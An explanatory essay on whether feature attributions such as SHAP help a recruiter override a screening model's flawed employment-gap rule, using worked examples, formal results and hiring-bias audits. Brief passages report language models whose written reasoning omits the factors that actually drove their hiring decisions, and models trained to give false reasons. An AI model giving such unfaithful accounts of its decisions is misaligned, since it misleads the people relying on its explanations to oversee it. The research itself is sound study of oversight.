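# Do explanations help people catch a model's flawed rule when they know something the model does not?

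## A model with a wrong rule and a reviewer who knows more

Employers, lenders and hospitals use machine-learning models to make first judgements, such as whether to interview an applicant or approve a loan. A person often reviews each one and can accept or overrule it. Because the judgement alone gives the reviewer little to check, developers may attach an explanation, usually a feature attribution, which scores how much each input pushed that output up or down. Supporters expect these explanations to help reviewers notice when a model is wrong. This seems most plausible when the reviewer knows something about the case that the model was not given. Few experiments have tested exactly that situation.

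### An employment gap and a phone call

A company might use a model to screen job applications. The model marks applicants as dismissed from a job whenever there is a long gap before their next one. One applicant has a gap of fourteen months, and the recruiter reviewing her file knows from a phone call with her that she spent those months on parental leave.

The model applies a flawed rule, one that gives wrong outputs for an identifiable class of cases. The parental leave is benign context, a fact that makes a suspicious-looking feature innocent. It is also private information, because the recruiter has it and the model does not. A final decision by the recruiter that differs from the model's output is an override, and letting the wrong mark stand is over-reliance.

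A correction can fail at several points. The explanation may not show that the gap produced the mark. The recruiter may see that it did and find the inference sensible, since many people think badly of gaps. She may not connect the gap with what she heard on the phone. She may also be too busy to open the explanation, or reluctant to contradict a system her employer paid for.

### A fact the model lacks and a fact it ignores

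Two situations look the same to the recruiter. In one, the application form has fields for dates but not for reasons, so the model never receives any information about the leave. In the other, the applicant wrote "parental leave" on her résumé, and the model received those words but gave her the same mark.

The two situations call for different remedies. If the model never received the fact, improving the model alone cannot recover it. The recruiter knows something the model does not, and the company must either rely on her or add a field to the form. If the model received the fact but did not use it, the recruiter has no private information. She only has to read the résumé better than the model did, and next year's model may read it as well as she does. An experiment on one situation is therefore weak evidence about the other.

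Human employers can ignore the reason for an employment gap too. Harvard Kennedy School's *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps* describes a field experiment in which Ariella Kristal and colleagues sent fictitious applications from a mother to 9,022 British employers in 2019 and 2020. Some résumés showed a gap and explained it as childcare, and others showed it without explanation. A redesigned version hid the gap by giving only the number of years in each job. It drew about 15% more callbacks than the résumés with a gap, explained or not, which suggests that the explanation helped the applicant little.

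Software can also omit a fact that an applicant stated. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, had language models summarise résumés that mentioned parental leave. GPT-3.5's summaries kept the mention in roughly 23% to 65% of cases, depending on the job category and the applicant's name. If a summary kept the dates but dropped the reason, a second model that scored only the summary would have no explanation for the gap.

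### Three ways for a rule to be wrong

The gap rule may be false in general. If most long gaps among this company's applicants come from study, illness or care for relatives, the mark is wrong in most cases. A recruiter with ordinary knowledge of working life could then see the problem without knowing anything about a particular applicant.

Suppose instead that most long gaps in this pool do follow a dismissal, and that parents returning from leave are a minority whom the data do not identify. The rule is then right on average but wrong for these parents, and its accuracy over the whole pool will look respectable. A recruiter who drops the rule will make more mistakes than one who keeps it. The only way to improve on it is to know which applicants are returning parents, so the phone call is most useful here.

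A rule may also rely on a proxy, an input that stands in for a protected trait such as sex. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts the best-known case, an internal résumé tool that Amazon later discontinued. The tool had learned from ten years of male-dominated hiring data and marked down résumés containing "women's", as in "women's chess club". Employment gaps can also be a proxy for sex. Frermann, Njoto and colleagues (2023), in *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, point out that women's CVs are more likely than men's to show parental leave, so a penalty on leave falls mainly on women even if the model never receives the applicant's sex.

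A proxy rule can be accurate and still be objectionable, so checking it against outcomes will not always expose it. The same proxy can also carry both legitimate and objectionable information. A long employment gap in a fast-moving trade may mean some loss of practice, which an employer may legitimately weigh, and it may also mean motherhood. *PopResume* (2026), a dataset and audit method for résumé screeners, separates disparities that run through job-relevant qualifications from those that run through demographic proxies. A recruiter looking at one applicant has no such method, so when she sees that the gap counted heavily, she has to judge for herself what it stood for.

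### What appears on the recruiter's screen

A feature attribution for the applicant might look like this, with invented numbers. The model puts the probability of a past dismissal at 81%, against 30% for the average applicant. A short bar chart below shows how the applicant's features account for the difference. The fourteen-month gap adds 42 points, two jobs in three years add 14, and a university degree subtracts 5. Such scores usually come from SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, or LIME, which fits a simple model to the cases near this one.

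If the model never received the parental leave, the chart omits it. If the model received it and ignored it, a complete chart would list "parental leave" with a bar close to zero, and an alert recruiter could tell the two cases apart. But many charts show only the few largest bars, which makes the two cases look the same.

A feature attribution differs from feature transparency, which tells people which inputs a model uses ("This system considers employment dates") but not how it weighs them. It also differs from the reasons a language model writes beside its answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of an application at a time and, when the decision flipped, checked whether the written reasoning cited that attribute. Across seven language models, they found hiring decisions that shifted by three to five percentage points with the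 applicant's sex or the ethnic association of a name, mostly without the reasoning citing either. Attribution scores do not depend on the model's account of itself, but they also need checking. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, warns that attribution methods can yield plausible explanations of an unreliable or biased model.

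### Counting the corrections

Suppose a gap leads the model to mark 200 applicants as dismissed, and the mark is right for 50 and wrong for 150. The recruiter overrides 60 of the wrong marks and 5 of the right ones. Her catch rate, the share of the model's wrong outputs that she overrides, is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Her wrongful override rate, the share of its right outputs that she overrides, is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Her review raises the number of correct verdicts from 50 to 105, which are the 60 wrong marks she overrode and the 45 right marks she left alone. She misses the other 90 wrong marks.

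The gain depends on the pool as well as the reviewer. The change in correct verdicts equals the catch rate times the number of wrong marks, minus the wrongful override rate times the number of right marks. The table shows this calculation for the example and for a second pool in which the rule is right on average.

| Marks right / wrong | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Correct before review | Correct after review |
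|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 150 | 40% | 10% | 50 | 105 |
| 50 / 150 | 100% | 100% | 50 | 150 |
| 150 / 50 | 40% | 10% | 150 | 155 |
| 150 / 50 | 40% | 20% | 150 | 140 |

When the rule is mostly wrong, a recruiter who reverses every mark without reading any files gets 45 more verdicts right than a careful recruiter. When the rule is mostly right, the careful recruiter's overrides add only 5 correct verdicts, and a slightly more suspicious recruiter's overrides reduce the total. Distrust makes people reverse more of the model's correct marks as well as more of its wrong ones, so a study that reports only a higher catch rate doesn't show whether the explanation made people more discerning or just more distrustful.

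The pairing is worthwhile if the person and the model together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. Neither rate measures this. If the recruiter would have judged 120 of the 200 applicants correctly without seeing the marks, then judging 105 correctly with them is a loss, even with a 40% catch rate. The counts also leave out the applicants the model did not mark, some of whom an employer had dismissed.

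### How realistic the example is

Some companies do use crude rules about employment gaps. In an interview in the Harvard Gazette's *new study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021), a researcher on that study said that half of US companies filtered out applicants who had been out of work for the last six months or had a longer gap in their history. Those filters remove applicants without labelling the gap a dismissal, but the effect on a parent returning from leave is much the same.

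Direct tests of how language models treat parental leave date from 2023. Veldanda and colleagues took 334 real résumés from information technology, teaching and construction and added a sentence about two years of maternity or paternity leave to some of them. They then asked each model whether the résumé suited its job category. When résumés mentioned maternity leave, Claude-2 accepted 17 percentage points fewer of the suitable ones in information technology and 13 points fewer in teaching. Google's Bard showed almost no difference, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference on full résumés. Because the résumés disclosed the leave, the lower acceptance rates are evidence that a model ignored this benign fact or held it against the applicant. When the researchers probed a smaller open model, Alpaca, one reason it gave for rejection was that mentioning maternity leave "could be seen as a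 liability".

Frermann and colleagues got a similar result by asking ChatGPT to rate CVs from 0 to 100, thirty times each, for six occupations. Swapping male and female names did not change the ratings, but adding a parental-leave gap lowered them in all six occupations, for both mothers and fathers. In a later field study by the same group, *Bias and Discrimination Against Women and Parents in Semi‐Automated Hiring Systems* (2025), Njoto, Cheong and colleagues sent CVs to 211 US job advertisements and found that fathers with extended leave were penalised most heavily. Employers' replies reflect decisions by both software and people, so the penalty cannot be attributed to a model alone.

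The 2023 models are several generations old, and language models' hiring biases have changed since. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen language models with paired résumés and found that every model released in 2024 or later either showed no racial gap or slightly favoured Black-coded names. That result concerns race rather than leave, but it is a good reason not to quote the 2023 leave penalties as current.

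The closest recent test of employment gaps offers evidence against a penalty, though it measured opinions. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether people with an employment gap perform as well on the job as people without one, and also put the opposite claim to them. All ten leaned towards "as well", scoring from +0.34 to +1.78 on a scale from −2 to +2. The statements did not mention parental leave, and no model had to score a résumé. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models' decisions can depart from their written reasons, so a model's agreement with a fair-minded statement is weak evidence of how it will rank applicants.

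One student project did have a model score résumés, and its result went the other way. Moone (2026), in *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening*, reports that Shatakshi Bhatnagar and her team at the University of Illinois wrote several versions of a résumé for each of twenty job descriptions. The model clearly marked down the versions with an unexplained gap of one or two years. The team presented this work in 2025 and acknowledged that the sample was small. Not every hiring tool contains such a rule. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) examines a matching system that does not evaluate continuity of employment at all, and notes that bias could still enter when the recruiter interprets the result. In that case, the flawed rule may come from the recruiter rather than the model.

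Outside hiring, a lawsuit alleges something close to the running example. On July 13, 2026, twenty-six Meta employees sued the company over a round of about 8,000 layoffs. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* reports their claim that Meta ranked staff partly by activity data and AI-assisted scores that a person on protected leave could not accumulate. Eight of the plaintiffs are women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four are men who had taken parental leave. Meta says that the claims have no merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. On July 17 a judge declined to halt the layoffs while the claims go to private arbitration, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. judge won't block Meta from laying off workers*. The claims were still described as allegations in September, in Starr's (2026) *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of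 AI Bias Claims*.

If the allegations are true, the scoring system never received the missing fact. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, explains that twelve weeks of leave mean fewer code commits, so a system that totals output without adjusting for absence counts the leave against the employee. A manager would normally know who had been away, but the note argues that this helps only if the manager understands how the system built the ranking and has real authority to override it.

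## What an explanation can add to private knowledge

A manager who knows which employees were on leave still has to work out whether a particular low score reflects the leave or something else. The recruiter has the same problem. She learned by phone that parental leave explains the applicant's fourteen-month gap, and if the model had nothing else to go on, she could reverse the mark. But the model may also have found a record, in a database she cannot open, that an employer once dismissed the applicant from another job. The leave has no bearing on that record. An explanation is useful to her if it shows whether the gap or the record led to the mark.

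### The recruiter's case in numbers

This example uses invented figures and covers only the returning parents whom the model marks as dismissed. In 70% of these cases, the model relies on the employment gap alone, and the chance that an employer really dismissed the applicant is 5%. In the other 30%, it relies on a dismissal record, and the chance is 90%, since a few records are mistaken or belong to someone else with the same name. The recruiter knows these figures and considers accepting a wrong mark as bad as rejecting a correct one, so she should accept a mark only when she thinks the chance of a dismissal is above 50%.

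Without an explanation, she cannot tell the cases apart, so she has to give the same answer for everyone in the group. Her best answer is "not dismissed", which is wrong in 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 90% = 30.5% of cases. With an explanation that names the evidence, she answers "not dismissed" when she sees the gap, which is wrong 5% of the time, and "dismissed" when she sees the record, which is wrong 10% of the time. Overall, she is wrong in 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 6.5% of cases.

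The improvement comes entirely from applicants with a record, because the explanation changes her answer only for them. It stops her from overriding most of the marks that are right. Without it, she overrides every mark and so catches all the wrong ones. With it, her catch rate drops to about 96%, which on its own would make the explanation look slightly harmful, but her wrongful override rate falls from 100% to about 11%.

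The explanation would not help a recruiter who had not made the call and so did not know about the leave. Suppose that marks based only on a gap are right 60% of the time across all applicants. She would then accept the mark whether the display showed the gap or the record. The table compares recruiters who face the same group of returning parents.

| What the recruiter has | Her answer | Share of answers that are wrong |
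|---|---|---|
| Neither the call nor an explanation | Always "dismissed" | 69.5% |
| The explanation only | Always "dismissed" | 69.5% |
| The call only | Always "not dismissed" | 30.5% |
| The call and the explanation | Depends on the evidence shown | 6.5% |

The gain also depends on the wording of the display. If it shows "employment history" whether the mark rests on the gap or on the record, she errs 30.5% of the time, as often as she would with no explanation. A developer who groups related inputs under one heading would produce this display. Unreliable labels also reduce the gain. If the display names the wrong evidence in one case in five, she errs 23.9% of the time, and once it does so in about 28% of cases, the explanation no longer helps her.

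### Explanations as signals

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) generalize this calculation in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They describe a decision by a state of the world that the person cannot observe (whether an employer dismissed the applicant), the signals she can observe (the mark, the call, the display), the actions open to her, and a payoff for each action in each state. Their benchmark is the average payoff of a rational user who knows the joint probabilities of signals and states and takes the best action after every signal. This is R(V) = E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | V]], where u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s and V is the set of signals. The value of a signal is how much R rises when the user gains it. If a right answer has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one 0, the explanation raises the recruiter's benchmark from 0.695 to 0.935, so its value is 0.24.

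Information theorists would call the label "employment history" a garbling of the more specific labels, because anyone could derive it from them without knowing more about the applicant. The statistician David Blackwell proved that a garbled signal never has a higher benchmark than the original, whatever the payoffs.

The same theorem limits what explanations in general can add. A feature attribution is calculated from the model's inputs and output, so a rational user who already has those could calculate it herself. Guo and colleagues prove that the explanation then does not raise her benchmark. If she sees every input, even the model's output adds nothing. The recruiter in the example gains only because she cannot see the dismissal record, which is one of the model's inputs.

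A real recruiter might have missed it. Guo and colleagues allow for people who misread the features or who choose badly given what they believe. An attribution could help such people by making the relevant evidence easier to find, but how much it helps has to be tested in experiments. Someone with no idea how the inputs or the outputs relate to the truth cannot benefit unless the explanation directly states something like the probability that the model is right.

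Readers can also learn from what a short display leaves out. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model an algorithm that picks a few features of a case to show a busy reader, and hiring is one of their examples. A sophisticated reader considers why the algorithm chose those features, while a naive reader takes them at face value. Suppose the recruiter's display has room for one item and lists the record whenever there is one. If it lists the gap, a sophisticated recruiter concludes that there is no record and puts the chance of a dismissal at 5%. A naive recruiter already knew about the gap, so she stays at 30.5%. Both answer "not dismissed", but if company rules let a recruiter clear an applicant only when the chance is below 10%, the naive recruiter has to leave in place a mark that is probably wrong.

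Guo and Spiess show that a selection rule that is ideal for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. Their proofs assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing and that the reader knows how the features are distributed. The reader has no private information in their main model, but they add it in an extension.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Their unaided judgements were poor, capturing only about a fifth of the improvement over a fixed guess that the text made possible. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the classifier raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (confidence interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, and random highlights contain no information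 about how the classifier decides, so that information probably accounts for little of the gain.

In Bansal and colleagues' 2021 study, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The reanalysis found that the explanations added almost no information beyond what the participants' own decisions already reflected, so the researchers could have predicted this result before running the study. Both experiments used classifiers that predate today's language models, and both included feature attributions. Neither included a planted flawed rule, and the participants had no private information because they read the same text as the classifier.

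When people hold private information, researchers usually cannot list it among the signals. Guo and colleagues suggest giving the ideal user people's unaided decisions as an extra signal. If the benchmark then rises above what the model's inputs allow, people knew something the inputs lacked. Researchers have also begun to build explanations around this measure of value.

### What the reader has to know already

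The recruiter without the phone call illustrates a more general result. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things a person might understand: the correct answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. They prove that when people can already see the model's answer but have no knowledge of the task, an explanation calculated from the model alone cannot improve their understanding of the correct answer or of the model's errors, so complementarity is impossible.

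Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The explanation highlights "basketball", and the alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with sport. The alien cannot tell whether the association is right.

The proof covers judgements of a single case, not learning over many cases, and assumes that the model's answer is already the best it could give from its inputs. It also assumes that the explanation contains nothing from outside the model. A developer could relax this last assumption by reporting how often the model is right when it relies on a given feature, as Chen and colleagues suggest. If the display showed that marks based on a gap alone are right only 40% of the time, even a recruiter who had made no call would have grounds to override them.

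Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of task knowledge that can make an attribution useful: knowing that an input is irrelevant to the question, and knowing that the model uses it in the wrong direction. Both are general beliefs about the task, whereas the phone call gives the recruiter a fact about one applicant. To use that fact, she also needs the general belief that parental leave is not a dismissal. The explanation helps when she knows enough to discount one piece of evidence but not enough to settle the verdict. If she had learned for certain that no employer had ever dismissed the applicant, she would not need the explanation, because the mark itself would show her the error.

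Chen and colleagues illustrated the argument with an experiment in which 242 people guessed from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers scripted the model's predictions and highlighted either age or education as the reason. Participants agreed with the model 54.3% of the time when they saw the real labels, and 70.6% of the time when the features were relabelled "A" and "B", which removed any basis for judgement.

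Seventy participants believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with predictions that fitted these beliefs 90.7% of the time when the display highlighted education as the reason, and 83.6% when it highlighted age and implied that income falls with age. The implausible reason therefore lowered agreement by only about 7 points. Participants agreed with predictions that went against their beliefs in about a quarter of cases or fewer, but that could have happened even if they had ignored the highlights. The experiment included a simple attribution and some implausible rules, but no private information about particular people. It measured agreement, so it cannot show whether anyone became more accurate.

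### When the person and the model share evidence

A recruiter who distrusts a long employment gap may take a model's unfavorable mark as confirmation. If the mark is based on the same gap, she has counted one fact twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong have measured the related habit of averaging one's own view with the model's, which can also ignore overlap between the two.

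In the model, a person and an AI system each estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of clues, each a noisy reading of that quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision, τ, is the inverse of the variance of a source's errors. If the person ignores the overlap, her expected squared error is 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where τ_A is the AI's precision and T is the sum of the precisions of the AI, the person and her starting belief. The table applies the paper's formulas with an overlap of two thirds and a precision of 1 for both the person and her starting belief.

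| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Together, allowing for overlap | Together, ignoring overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.483 | 0.507 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.438 | 0.469 |

In the top row, the weak AI makes the careless person do worse than she would alone, even though it contains new information. In the bottom row, she does better than she would alone but worse than the AI would without her. The person who allows for the overlap does best in every row. Amin and colleagues show that a weak AI can cause this harm only when the overlap exceeds one half. Below that, even a careless person gains from any AI, though a strong enough AI will still do better without her.

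These results assume normally distributed errors, squared-error losses, and a person who knows how reliable each source is and whose only mistake is ignoring the overlap. The model does not include explanations, but Amin and colleagues suggest interfaces that separate new information from redundant information. An attribution that shows the gap would partly do this, because the recruiter could see that the mark repeats information she already has.

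Her phone call fits the formal model less well, because that model treats clues as independent readings of the truth that add to one another. The news about parental leave instead removes the force of the gap, a clue behind both her own judgment and the mark. A recruiter who only discounts the mark for overlap will stop counting the gap twice, but will still count it once as evidence of a dismissal.

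The calculation also assumes she knows probabilities that few recruiters would know. Suppose she wrongly believed that 60% of the marks rest on a record, when the true share is 30%. Without an explanation, she would put the chance of a dismissal at 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 90% = 56%, accept every mark, and be wrong 69.5% of the time. With an explanation that identifies the evidence, she does not need to know the split, and her error rate stays at 6.5%.

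*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines a rational user who is unsure how good the AI is. If she knew how good it was, she could benefit from anything it added to her own information. Even without knowing, she can guarantee a gain if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors do not tend to coincide with hers. If their errors do tend to coincide, she can guarantee a gain only if the AI is good enough, and her own judgement noisy enough, to make up for it.

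In forecasting and social-science data, Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and language models' errors tend to coincide. Instructing the models to look for factors that others may have missed weakened this tendency but did not reliably remove it. A recruiter who is as suspicious of gaps as the model likewise goes wrong on the same applicants. The phone call stops her errors from coinciding with the model's for the applicants it covers. Byun and Wilder do not model explanations, so the advantage of seeing the evidence behind a mark is inferred from the arithmetic in the recruiter example.

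### What a disagreement suggests

When a mark comes without an explanation, the recruiter may also try to guess why the model disagrees with her. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) build an economic model of that guess in *Attribution and Persuasion*. They use "attribution" to mean the person's own account of why she and the AI disagree, rather than a set of feature scores. She may think she overlooked something the AI detected, which they call an attention difference, or that both used the same information but interpreted it differently, which they call a comprehension difference. In one of their examples, a hiring manager sees an employment gap as a warning, while the AI treats it as unrelated to future performance. The recruiter's case is the reverse, since the model is the one that sees a warning.

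In their model, a person always changes her mind when the AI points out a feature she overlooked. When the AI only interprets a feature she has already considered differently from her, she changes her mind only if she is unsure enough of her own judgement. If the AI gives no reasons, she cannot tell whether she missed something or the AI just disagrees with her interpretation, so she gives some weight to the possibility that she missed something. A recommendation without reasons can therefore persuade people who would have rejected it if they had seen the reasons.

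The recruiter knows about the leave, so she would put the chance of a dismissal at 5% if she could see that a mark rested on the gap. Without an explanation, her estimate is 30.5%, because the mark might rest on a record. If 60% of marks rested on records, her estimate would be 56%, and she would accept every mark, including those that rest only on parental leave. She would be wrong 44% of the time, against 8% with an explanation. Li and colleagues also conclude that a person who only wants the right answer does at least as well when she can see the AI's evidence, even though she will sometimes be harder to persuade.

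The persuasion result depends on Li and colleagues' assumption that the person and the AI sometimes miss a feature that is there but never see one that is not. Hiding the reasons makes the AI less persuasive if these mistakes are reversed, or if the person starts with "yes" and the AI recommends "no". The recruiter starts with "not dismissed" and the model disagrees, which is the case where hiding the reasons makes the AI more persuasive.

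Their best-known result concerns reviewers who want to look competent. A weak reviewer may refuse to defer to the AI on a matter of judgement because a strong reviewer would refuse, and deferring would make her look weak. If the AI doesn't show its reasons, strong reviewers also defer to it, in case they missed something, so the weak reviewer can follow good advice without looking weak. Li and colleagues show that decisions can then be more accurate overall, if weak reviewers are common enough and the AI reads the evidence better than they do.

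With a flawed rule, the last of those conditions fails when the recruiter knows the benign context, because she then interprets the gap better than the model does. Li and colleagues add that the benefit of hiding reasons may disappear if someone checks the decisions afterwards, because a reviewer who was right to resist the model can then prove it. A past dismissal is often easy to check, because the company can ask the previous employer.

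## What a feature attribution shows of a rule, and what it leaves out

In the calculations above, the recruiter's display showed the evidence behind each mark. A feature attribution only scores the inputs, so whether she can use it to recognise a flawed rule depends on what the scores measure.

### The scores for two models

The game-theory formula behind SHAP scores, or Shapley values, is the work of the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953. In SHAP the contributors are the model's inputs, and the total they share is the model's output for this applicant minus its average output. The calculation needs a value v(S) for every group of inputs S. This is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among applicants generally. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*,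 give the formula for the score of input i among n inputs:

φ(i) = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in the average output when i joins S. The score is therefore the average change that i makes over every order of adding the inputs.

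Suppose that 20% of applicants have an employment gap, 50% include a note about leave, and the two are independent. (In practice, people with gaps are more likely to write such notes, but assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic.) A flawed model marks everyone with a gap as dismissed. A sound model marks only those with a gap and no note. Each model outputs 1 if it marks the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. This applicant has both a gap and a note.

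| Inputs fixed at the applicant's values | Flawed model's average output | Sound model's average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gap | 1 | 0.5 |
| Note | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gap and note | 1 | 0 |

Two inputs can be added in two orders. In the flawed model, adding the gap raises the average from 0.2 to 1 in either order, and adding the note never changes it. The gap therefore scores +0.8 and the note scores 0.

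In the sound model, each feature's contribution depends on which comes first. If the gap comes first, it raises the average from 0.1 to 0.5, and the note then lowers it to 0. If the note comes first, it lowers the average from 0.1 to 0, and the gap then changes nothing. The gap's score is the mean of +0.4 and 0, which is +0.2. The note's score is the mean of −0.5 and −0.1, which is −0.3.

### Zeros and missing bars

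The note's attribution of zero is the sign that the model is flawed, but a chart that shows only the largest bars leaves it out.

The sound model's −0.3 for the note is large enough to appear on a chart, but that model did not mark the applicant, so a recruiter who reviews only marked applicants has no such chart to compare with hers. To spot the flaw, she has to expect a large negative bar for the note and notice that it is missing.

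If the application form has no field for a note, the gap is the only input. It again scores +0.8, and the leave has no bar. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, point out that SHAP, LIME and other methods that work by altering inputs can explain a system only in terms of those inputs.

Their own method avoids this restriction by fitting a simple additive model to predict outputs the system has already produced. The investigator can include facts the system never received as predictors. In one test, they had GPT-4.1-nano screen résumés for an IT job, then added each applicant's race, gender and political orientation to the data for the explanation. All three had negligible importance.

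An employer that keeps leave records could use the same approach to check whether leave predicts a mark. It probably would, since people who take long leave have gaps. That would show that the marks tend to fall on people who took leave, but not that the system had information about the leave. A phone call that only a recruiter remembers is not in any dataset, so this method cannot give it a bar either.

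A zero can also appear when the model does use the input. Consider a third model, which gives probabilities of a dismissal:

| | No note | Note |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 10% | 40% |
| Gap | 90% | 70% |

For the applicant with a gap, the note lowers the probability by 20 points, but its Shapley value is zero because the value averages two contributions that cancel. Adding the note after the gap lowers the average prediction from 80% to 70%. Adding it first raises the average from 36% to 46%, because most applicants have no gap, and the model wrongly raises their probability when they have a note.

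Létoffé and colleagues give a starker case, a small decision tree in which only one of three inputs can change the output for a given instance. That input scores 0. The other two score about +0.08 and −0.5, even though changing either or both would leave the output the same. They propose replacing v(S) with a function based on which inputs are enough to guarantee the output.

If the software allows it, the recruiter can answer her question about the note more simply by deleting the note and running the model again. When she does, the flawed model still marks the applicant, whereas the third model's probability rises from 70% to 90%.

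### An input without the inference

A bar that reads "employment gap, +42 points" identifies an input, but the recruiter has to judge the inference that an applicant with a long gap was dismissed by an employer. When the output is a probability of dismissal, the recruiter can work out most of that inference, but the bar doesn't show what it is based on. The model may have learned it from reliable records in which long gaps often followed dismissals, or from labels that earlier recruiters guessed.

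When the output is "do not interview", the bar is even less informative, because the model may be using the employment gap as a proxy for dismissal, lapsed skills or caring duties. Knowing that the gap was parental leave rules out only dismissal, and if the model has learned to mark down caring duties, it is penalising the leave itself.

The bar also doesn't show where the rule stops applying. Suppose one model marks every gap over six months and another marks only gaps over twelve. If 20% of applicants exceed six months and 10% exceed twelve, the fourteen-month gap scores +0.8 in the first model and +0.9 in the second. Nobody could work out the cut-off from that difference. One applicant's chart also wouldn't show an exception for a group such as teachers.

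Several charts together are more useful than one. In the example with notes, the flawed model gives a gap +0.8 whether or not the applicant wrote a note, while the sound model gives it +0.2 with a note and +0.6 without one. A recruiter who knew why a dozen applicants had been away could notice that the flawed model's bar for the gap stays the same whatever the reason.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how well attributions help a reader work out a model's rule from its inputs. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to follow randomly generated decision trees. Each tree used one to four of ten named fields to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car.

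An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, wrote down a rule, and used it to predict other decisions. Some agents also received attribution scores for each field. The researchers calculated these from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and did not test SHAP or LIME. The table covers models that had no training in explaining themselves and uses the best attribution method, relevance patching. The field score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the fields in the agent's rule match those in the planted rule.

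| Fields in the rule | Accuracy, decisions only | Accuracy, with attributions | Field score, decisions only | Field score, with attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0 | 56.7 |

With four fields, attributions greatly improved the agents' knowledge of which fields mattered but hardly improved their predictions. A decision tree with four fields uses them in fifteen separate tests, and an agent that knows the fields still doesn't know the cut-offs. Interpreting the examples more cleverly would not have helped much, since a program that took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples got only 58.2% right.

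Written reasons could help more than attributions, but only when they were true. Zhong and colleagues trained some models to state their real rule after each decision, including the direction of each test. Agents that read these statements averaged 81.8% accuracy, against 79.4% for agents with attributions. Other models learned to give false reasons that cited irrelevant fields. Agents that read those averaged 73.1%, compared with 75.0% for agents that saw only decisions and 78.7% for agents with attributions.

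The experiment measures only whether agents can recover a rule, because the planted rules were arbitrary rather than wrong and no agent had private information. Its ten clearly labelled fields make it a favourable case. A rule such as "gap over a year and no note" would count as a two-field tree, the size at which attributions helped accuracy most.

### Different models with the same scores

The recruiter might only want to know whether a shorter gap would have lowered this applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that attributions cannot be relied on even for that if the method is complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if its scores for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus the model's average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each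 input's score depends only on its own effect.

Suppose two models use no feature except the length of the gap. The first gives every applicant a 50% chance of a past dismissal. The second gives 50% at fourteen months, adding ten points for each month above that and subtracting ten for each month below, up to a limit, and its average over all applicants is also 50%. Because the scores must add up to the output minus the average, a fourteen-month gap scores zero in both models. Shortening that gap by two months would leave the first model's probability unchanged and lower the second's by 20 points.

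Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any behaviour a reader might want to tell apart. The average depends partly on how the model behaves far from the applicant, so changing that behaviour can produce any score without changing how the model behaves near the applicant. Their theorem shows that, in the worst case, a reader who uses only the scores has a specificity no higher than one minus her sensitivity. If she correctly identifies models that react to the gap at least 80% of the time, she may correctly identify models that don't at most 20% of the time. She could do as well by ignoring the scores and randomly guessing "reacts" 80% of the time.

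The theorem applies to models flexible enough to take many shapes, including ordinary neural networks. It covers inputs with more than a few possible values, such as the length of a gap in months, but not a yes-or-no field for a leave note. For linear models, the scores recover the model's behaviour exactly.

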